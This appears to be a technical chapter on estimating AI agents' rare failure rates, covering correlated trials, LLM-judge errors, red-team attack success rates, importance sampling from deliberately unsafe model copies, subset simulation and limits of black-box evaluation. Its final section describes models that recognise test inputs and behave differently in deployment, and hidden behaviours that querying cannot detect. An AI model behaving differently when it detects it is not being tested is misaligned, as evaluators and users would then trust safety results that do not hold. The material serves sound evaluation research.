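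Running a language model many times can be slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a social simulation in which a language model controlled one of the agents. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the original version. Twenty were enough because the goal was only a rough average and the runs hardly differed. At the same speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours on that machine and 29,956 would take five months.

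### Repeated prompts

Suppose an assessor has 100 prompts and samples 100 replies to each. This looks like 10,000 trials, but if a prompt is harmless, its hundredth reply will probably be harmless too. With $N$ replies, $m$ for each prompt, and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two replies to the same prompt, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

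If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 replies to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to $10{,}000/(1+99\times 0.5)$, or about 198, independent trials. If every reply passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, not the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 independent trials. Sampling more replies per prompt barely helps, because 100 prompts with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent trials. Sampling one reply to each of 10,000 different prompts would be much better.

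The correlation is also hard to estimate. An assessor can estimate it from how failures cluster, but not when a test produces no failures. The cautious choice is to count each prompt as one trial, which here leaves 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a Bayesian approach to unknown correlation. In its calculations for autonomous vehicles, failures increase the amount of further testing needed, and they increase it more when they are consecutive.

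### Mistakes by the grader

With tens of thousands of conversations to check, the grader is often another language model. Suppose the policy fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good trials. The share of trials it flags is

$$0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

Suppose 30,000 conversations contain about 30 real failures, and a judge flags 27 of them along with 300 harmless conversations. The judge then flags about 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true failure rate, and roughly 92% of its flags are false.

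In principle, the assessor can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. But at these levels the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the assessor believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimated failure rate is 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the assessor believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

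Having a person read everything the judge flags is better, and it is feasible for 327 conversations. That removes the false alarms but leaves the missed failures. If the judge misses 10% of failures at random, supporting the refund claim takes about 33,300 conversations without a confirmed failure instead of 29,956. But the misses may not be random. If the judge does not recognise a certain kind of unauthorised refund, it will miss every instance, however many conversations are tested.

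Even a careful person sometimes cannot tell what the right answer was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst cannot tell from the log whether a crash was coming. The analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and may get it wrong. Salako and Muhammad's statistics assume correct labels and address a different problem, logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They show that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be conservative.

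### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an assessor plans for 299 clean trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 trials, where the table allows one failure. If there are two failures by then, the assessor continues to 628. Each row of the table is correct on its own, but the policy now has three chances to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass at one of them about 9% of the time rather than 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure.

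Starting over after each failure is worse. A policy that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. If the report includes only the last 299, nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Restarting is legitimate if the developer has changed the policy since the failure, because the assessor is then testing a new policy, but the report should still include the number of versions that failed.

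Budde and colleagues prefer Clopper–Pearson for a fixed number of trials, but warn that its guarantee no longer holds if the assessor recomputes the interval after every trial and stops once it is narrow enough. In the sound alternative they describe, the assessor allocates part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, uses that estimate to calculate how many trials are necessary, and then runs exactly that many. Wald's test is another option because its thresholds already account for a check after every trial.

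### Failure rates too low to test

All of these methods need more trials as the tolerated failure rate falls, and for some systems the number becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer whose probability of failing on a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. That is 1,141,550 years of testing for a single copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the computer meets the limit would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

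The calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays constant and that testing runs no faster than real use. The second assumption fails for a system that receives one input a day, each testable in a tenth of a second, so that system would need only 1.32 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli did not think faster testing would help in their case. It is more useful for a refund agent, because an assessor can run thousands of conversations at once.

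Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the problem. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 bugs removed to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier evidence no longer counts.

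Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require having already observed a billion. Their model also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that test conditions match real use. They thought it more honest to admit that nobody could demonstrate such reliability, and to design systems that do not depend on it. British nuclear regulators already did something like this by never assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

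*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for injuries takes less driving because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough.

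Critics have mainly challenged the size of the fleet. In December 2025, one calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, the 275 million miles would take about five months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, replied that the original question was whether to allow mass use at all. Putting 100,000 cars on the road answers it only after the public has taken the risk. Strigini concedes that the calculation assumes the car and the roads don't change, which is normally wrong, but points out that a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

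Repeated trials can support many ordinary claims about language-model agents, but almost no claims about catastrophic failures. A well-funded audit could test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Testing for a rate of one in a billion would take three billion conversations, and the developer would probably replace the model long before the test ended.

### What prior evidence can save

People have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, but the zero-failure formula leaves this out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include it. The assessor gives a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, and a floor below which no real car's rate could fall. The method then takes the least favourable prior belief that fits those two statements, so the assessor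 does not have to invent a probability for every possible rate.

With no failures, the result is simple. Let $p$ be the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The odds in favour of a safe car start at $\theta/(1-\theta)$, and $n$ clean miles multiply them by about $e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles needed is

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

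Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million clean miles to show that it is at least as safe as a human, compared with 275 million under the classical method. An assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. For the refund agent, 90% prior confidence in a failure rate below one in a million would cut the test from 29,956 conversations to about 7,500.

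The weakness of this approach is that the reduction in testing is only as well justified as the prior. At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires zero miles, because the assessor has already assumed the conclusion. For a car, reasons for the prior could include a simple, separately verified braking system. For the refund agent, they could include a payment tool that refuses most improper refunds.

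A developer's past successes are limited evidence that its next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects. If we start with no opinion about the method's success rate, the expected chance of success on the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so it takes eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

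A failure during the test also greatly increases the number of miles needed by an assessor with a strong prior. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the 90% assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, more than three times as many as an assessor who started out treating every failure rate as equally likely. This is because the least favourable prior must now account for a death that a car meeting the goal would almost never cause. However many miles the car drives without a death, the method never supports a rate better than the original goal, since the assessor offered no evidence for a lower one.

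## Finding rare failures and measuring how rare they are

Ordinary trials are a slow way to study a rare failure because nearly all of them pass. An assessor can instead direct tests towards likely failures, either to find a single failure (falsification) or to estimate how likely failures are in the population the claim covers (rare-event estimation).

The two results are easy to confuse. Suppose a search finds the little-known paragraph that gets a refund from the retailer's agent half the time. That disproves the worst-case claim but provides almost no evidence about the average-case one.

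### Searching for a failure in a simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers search for failures in cars, aircraft and robots. The policy runs in a simulator, and the search algorithm controls the disturbances, which are the parts of the environment that can vary, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. The assessor also defines a measure of how close an episode came to failing. For aircraft collision avoidance, this can be the smallest distance between the two aircraft. An encounter in which they come within 600 feet is then a better starting point for the next test than one in which they stay 6,000 feet apart.

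The search is now an optimisation problem of finding the disturbances with the lowest cost. Simulated annealing, for instance, makes a small random change to the disturbances and keeps it if the cost falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the cost, so that it doesn't get stuck when it hasn't found a failure but every small change would raise the cost.

Bayesian optimisation is more efficient when each simulation takes a long time. It fits a statistical model to the episodes run so far that predicts the cost of untried disturbances and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests disturbances whose cost could be low, either because the predicted cost is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. Corso and colleagues note that it can also handle simulators in which the same disturbances lead to different outcomes.

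Both methods treat a whole sequence of disturbances as one object, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Adaptive stress testing builds the sequence one step at a time, using reinforcement learning. It also deals with a second problem, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. In many settings a search can almost always reach some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Finding that crash is not informative, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. At each step, the search receives the reward

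$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the episode has reached a failure}\\ -\lambda & \text{if time runs out without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the episodes that fail, the most probable one has the highest total. A crash that needs three 1-in-10 gusts of wind beats a crash that needs a single 1-in-10,000 gust, other things being equal.

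Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator was too complicated to control in detail, so the search only chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. Lee and colleagues examined encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not, and reported the results to the development team.

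### What an unsuccessful search shows

If the simulator is realistic, a failure found in this way proves that the policy can fail, and anybody can replay the episode to check. But falsification methods, which search for such failures, tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

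A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. An assessor who has run 10,000 directed tests without a failure cannot use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, because the tests were not independent draws from the test distribution. For example, the search may have run 9,000 of them in one small region where the policy does not fail.

Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well tests cover the space of disturbances. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. Good coverage quickly becomes impractical. Dividing each of the seven inputs of ACAS Xu into ten intervals gives 10 million cells for a single moment and 100 trillion for two. Coverage measures also give equal weight to likely and unlikely regions.

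With language models, the assessor also has to choose what to search over. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong attack surface. For example, a search over customers' messages will not find a refund that the agent makes because of text hidden in an uploaded receipt. They add that optimisers can also find failures too rare to ever come up in use.

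When a search finds no failures, the policy may rarely fail or the search may be too weak to find the failures. The report should therefore state the search's budget, the objective it minimised and the disturbances it could change. Running the same search on a copy of the policy with a known fault helps test the search. If it misses that fault, finding no others is only weak evidence that the policy has none.

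### Attack success rates

Red teaming is falsification by people or models who try to make a system misbehave. The result is often an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why this usually isn't a failure rate.

An attack success rate generally measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that work. A goal might be to obtain instructions for a phishing website, and it counts as achieved if any permitted attempt works. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A published comparison of two jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's refusals) on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 attempts at each goal and the second had one. The comparison therefore could not show that the first method was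 better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model's word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

The choice of goals matters as well. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate the providers' policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. The judge can also distort a comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems actually fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

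To turn an attack success rate into a failure rate, an assessor would need to know how often real users make each request and how many times they try. Red teams rarely have that information, but their work is still valuable because it can show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof", and it doesn't require a failure rate.

### Importance sampling

For an actual failure rate, the assessor can test dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 100 of the retailer's customers is dishonest, and that the agent gives in to 1 in 200 of these and never fails otherwise. The assessor makes half of the simulated customers dishonest. In 10,000 conversations, about 25 end in an unauthorised refund. Dishonest customers are 50 times as common in the test as in the shop, so each failure counts as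 only 0.02 of a failure. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{25\times 0.02}{10{,}000}=0.00005$$

or 1 in 20,000, which is correct. The relative error (the standard error as a share of the true rate) is about 20%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 conversations to do as well.

In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. With $f(x_i)=1$ if trial $i$ fails and 0 if it passes, the estimate from $N$ trials is

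$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

This estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every failure that real use can. It needs only black-box access when $x$ is the input, but the assessor has to know $p(x)$. If the assessor assumes that 1 customer in 100 is dishonest and the real figure is 1 in 50, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

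### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The same formula works when the request is fixed and the randomness comes from the language model's choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

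The 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Over the same number of attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would also flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that never produce a harmful one. The count of affected requests is therefore less reliable than the estimated probabilities for requests that fail more often.

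Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model instead. They average the model's activations on harmful and on safe examples, subtract the safe average from the harmful one, and add the result to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each counted as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000.

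Real weights vary much more than this. To reduce the variation, the method can blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. With these refinements, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. The 10,000 direct samples used as a check were far too few to confirm the lower figure, so its exact size is uncertain, but this barely affects the gap between the two. An assessor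 who measures the risk of only one wording therefore learns little about the overall risk for that topic.

The method requires access to the model's internals, both to build the unsafe copy and to compute the weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before replying. Applying it to an agent that spends an hour on a task would also require a model of how users and tools respond.

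### When the unsafe copy misses a failure

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any visible sign. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and half of these failures come from misreading a date and half from believing a sob story. The altered copy believes sob stories much more often, but misreads dates in only one conversation in a million. In 500 samples, the assessor will almost certainly see no misread date, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight of 50 is enough to raise the estimate to 10%, a thousand times too high.

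*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. They warn that the usual diagnostic, which checks whether the observed weights are fairly even, cannot detect a type of failure that never appeared in the sample. Their method trains the copy's weights to make the failure more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Unlike Angell and colleagues' approach, it does not need examples of the failure to start.

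They tested it on events whose true probability they could establish separately, down to one in a billion. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a 10% relative error. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the new method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of direct sampling, including the computation for training the copy. However, the models were small, the outputs were at most 50 tokens long, and the event was the appearance of a particular token, which is much simpler than an agent deleting a database. When the event was the appearance of three tokens in any order, the new method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and direct sampling needed less computation for the more common combinations.

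### Subset simulation

An assessor without the weights can approach a rare failure in stages. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the technique, which engineers developed to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. It writes one small probability as a product of larger ones. For collision avoidance with 100 samples a level, it goes like this:

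1. The assessor simulates 100 random encounters and notes how close the aircraft came in each. The ten closest set the first threshold, say 4,000 feet, which about 10% of encounters fall below.
2. Each of these ten becomes the start of a chain of small random changes. The chain rejects any change that takes the aircraft back above the threshold, and it favours likely encounters over unlikely ones in the right proportion. Ninety new encounters bring the total back to 100, all below 4,000 feet.
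3. The ten closest of these set the next threshold, and the procedure repeats until at least ten of the 100 encounters are actual failures.

If the assessor completes three levels and 25 of the 100 encounters in the last set are failures, the estimated failure rate is

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times\frac{25}{100}=0.00025$$

This takes $100+3\times 90=370$ queries. If we ignore the correlation between samples, the squared relative errors of the four factors add up. Each factor of 0.1 contributes $0.9/(100\times 0.1)=0.09$, and the last contributes $0.75/(100\times 0.25)=0.03$. The total is 0.30, so the relative error is $\sqrt{0.30}$, or about 55%. Direct sampling would need about 13,000 queries for the same relative error.

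Even an error of 55% may be small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 from 1 in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, the error falls to about 17%. The true errors are larger in both cases because encounters in the same chain resemble each other. In one of Zuev's examples, where the failure probability was known to be about 1 in 10 billion, 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion.

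The method relies on a score that shows when a failure is getting closer. Distance usually works for aircraft, but a refund agent either pays or does not, so the assessor has to invent a score, such as a judge's rating of how close the agent came to agreeing. If some failures happen suddenly, in conversations that scored as perfectly safe, the chains may never reach them, and the estimate would then leave them out.

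### RareTrap and its artificial prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a program called RareTrap. RareTrap only needs to send prompts and read replies, so it also works on closed models. The paper measures two behaviours that have a natural score, which are writing far too much (scored by the number of tokens) and endless repetition.

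It is easy to make small random changes to wind speeds, but not to text. RareTrap therefore draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using a small "surrogate" model's representation of tokens as points in space. A slight change to the numbers then changes some of the tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, followed by the target of 20,000. After 3,700 queries, the estimated probability of reaching the target was about 1 in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3% (about 1 in 77) after 1,900 queries. Part of this difference comes from Anthropic's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the randomly drawn prompts.

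RareTrap can finish after 200 evaluations only when the behaviour is not rare. It first tests 200 random prompts, which is direct sampling, and stops if at least 10% of them trigger the behaviour. Of 40 runs on models with open weights, 16 stopped at this stage and the other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with direct sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

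The larger limitation is that users don't type prompts like these, which consist of 40 tokens chosen using random numbers. The results also depend on the surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote more than 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but for only 0.9% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. If all models are tested with the same surrogate, the figures can rank them by how well they cope with strange input. To test the refund claim, the assessor would need a way to make small changes to realistic customer conversations and to know how likely each resulting conversation is.

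### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer who has tested a thousand requests may want to know what will happen over a million. If none of the thousand fails, the developer can't tell from the count alone whether the risk is small or minute. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample average is almost always zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

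Jones and colleagues get more out of each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the bad behaviour. Even requests that a model nearly always refuses have one. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only 1 request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

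for some constants $C$ and $k$. The method estimates both from the ten riskiest requests in the test and extends the curve. Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula says that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

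Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For a safety decision, forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. Their method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest.

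Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to compute with access to output probabilities, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They estimated the risk for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and used the results to predict the highest risk among the rest. For example, if 1 request in 1,000 has a risk above some limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests does is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test because the new requests were mostly other paraphrases of the same 309 questions.

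Both forecasts assume that future requests come from the same population as the tested ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers from one month to the next, but not for attackers, who notice what works and send more of it. Jones and colleagues never forecast to more than a thousand times as many requests as they tested, so an assessor who extends the curve from a thousand requests to a billion has no evidence that it keeps its shape.

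| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Black-box, plus control of the simulator or inputs | Nothing; it produces an example of a failure | Finds one kind of failure repeatedly, or searches in the wrong place |
| Red-team success rate | Black-box | The share of chosen goals met within the allowed attempts | Rises with more attempts, easier goals or a lenient judge |
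| Importance sampling over inputs | Black-box, plus the real frequency of each input | The failure rate in real use | Wrong frequencies, or failures that the test inputs rarely include |
| Importance sampling over replies | White-box | The chance of a bad reply to a given request | The unsafe copy misses some kinds of failure, and the estimate is usually too low |
| Subset simulation | Black-box, plus a score for closeness to failure | The failure rate in the population that the assessor defines | Failures that the score does not lead to, or an unrealistic population |
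| Forecasting from the largest risks | Output probabilities, or many replies to each request | The worst risk among a larger number of similar requests | New kinds of request, or a curve that changes shape beyond the test |

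## Where queries cannot settle the question

Sampling and directed search both evaluate a policy by its outputs on the inputs tested. Two policies can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and still behave differently in use. Suppose the retailer's refund agent handles text perfectly but approves any refund when the customer attaches a photo. The audit samples conversations from last year's logs, when the chat window hardly ever accepted photos. It can distinguish this agent from one that handles photos correctly only if the sample includes a photo.

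### A bound for passive sampling

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an assessor can be in this situation. The assessor draws inputs at random from the test distribution, reads the outputs, and estimates the policy's average loss in deployment. The result uses four quantities:

- $m$ is the number of test inputs.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input has the critical feature, here a photo.
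- $\delta$ is the probability that a deployment input has it.
- $L$ is the loss gap, the difference between the policy's average loss with the feature and without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an unauthorised refund counts as 1 and anything else as 0, $L$ is the difference between two failure rates.

The argument compares a safe policy with an unsafe one:

1. The unsafe policy gives the same outputs as the safe one except on inputs with the feature. In deployment its average loss is higher by at least $\delta L$.
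2. The chance that none of the $m$ test inputs has the feature is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
3. If none has it, both policies produce the same test record, so the assessor has to give the same estimate for both.
4. The true values are at least $\delta L$ apart, so the estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

However the assessor computes the estimate, its expected error for one of the two policies is therefore at least

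$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the audit has 10,000 conversations, a photo appears in 1 of 100,000 test conversations but in half of real ones, and the loss gap is 1. The bound is $0.25\times 0.5\times 0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.11, so in the worst case the estimated failure rate is off by at least 11 percentage points on average. The factor of 0.25 makes this bound cautious. When the two agents produce the same records, which happens about 90% of the time, the assessor's best guess is 25%, midway between their failure rates of 0% and 50%. That guess is 25 points off for either agent, so the average error is really about 23 points.

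After 10,000 conversations without a failure, an assessor would apply the rule of three and report a failure rate below 0.03%, not 25%. That is correct for the test distribution, but the agent fails in half of its real conversations. The audit would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including even one photo.

This is a worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The assessor also has to be unaware of the feature, since anyone who suspects that photos matter can add some to the test. But the feature can be commonplace. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region.

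### Better queries, or better inputs

An assessor who chooses each query in the light of earlier answers faces a much smaller bound:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers this is about 2 in a million, roughly 50,000 times smaller than 0.11, because $\delta$ has dropped out. The proof needs a feature that is equally rare everywhere, including in deployment, so that a clever query does no better than a random one. A policy that fails only when that feature is present does little harm in use. The theorem therefore does not show that an assessor who searches can be wrong by 11 points.

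For a larger gap between test results and behaviour in deployment, real inputs would have to often contain a feature that no search can find. Srivastava gets this gap only by relying on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and giving the deployment environment a secret that the assessor lacks. Cryptographic results show that some hidden behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient querying. That matters if somebody may have tampered with the policy, but an assessor can find a problem with photos by trying a photo.

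The paper also concludes that white-box access gets round the barrier. Its white-box assessor has a probe, a classifier that inspects the policy's internals and reports whether the critical feature is active. To estimate the deployment loss to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability $\eta$ of missing that target, the paper says it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

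deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. Here $\gamma$ is the quality of the probe, which is 1 if it never errs and 0 if it only guesses. Even with a perfect probe, an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 39,500 of each.

The comparison is uneven, because the paper lets the white-box assessor see deployment inputs and denies them to the black-box one. Suppose the black-box assessor had them too, and could grade the agent's replies. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed for the same precision:

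$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 738$$

Ten real conversations would probably expose the photo problem, since the chance that none contains a photo is about 1 in 1,000. The figure of 39,500 is sufficient rather than the smallest possible, so it does not show that probes are wasteful. The theorem also does not show that the weights, rather than the deployment inputs, remove the barrier.

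The proof also has a gap. It counts all 39,500 test inputs as evidence about the loss on inputs with the feature, although only test inputs with the feature are relevant. If each test input has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the feature, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 39,500 has it.

The weights could still help in other ways. They might reveal which feature matters, so the assessor knows to test photos, or help when nobody can grade the outputs. The theorem doesn't cover the first case because it assumes a working probe already exists.

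### Models that recognise tests

The situation is worse if the critical feature is a sign that the input is not a test, because then no test input has it. So $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many trials the assessor runs. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in roughly this way, using software that recognised the test.

Even without any plan to deceive, a policy's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a policy that has overfitted to how tests look from one that behaves well in tests to serve some other aim. The two behave alike in tests, so an assessor cannot tell from the results which one they have. Any systematic difference between test inputs and real ones, such as tidier prompts, can be enough of a sign, even if it is not conclusive.

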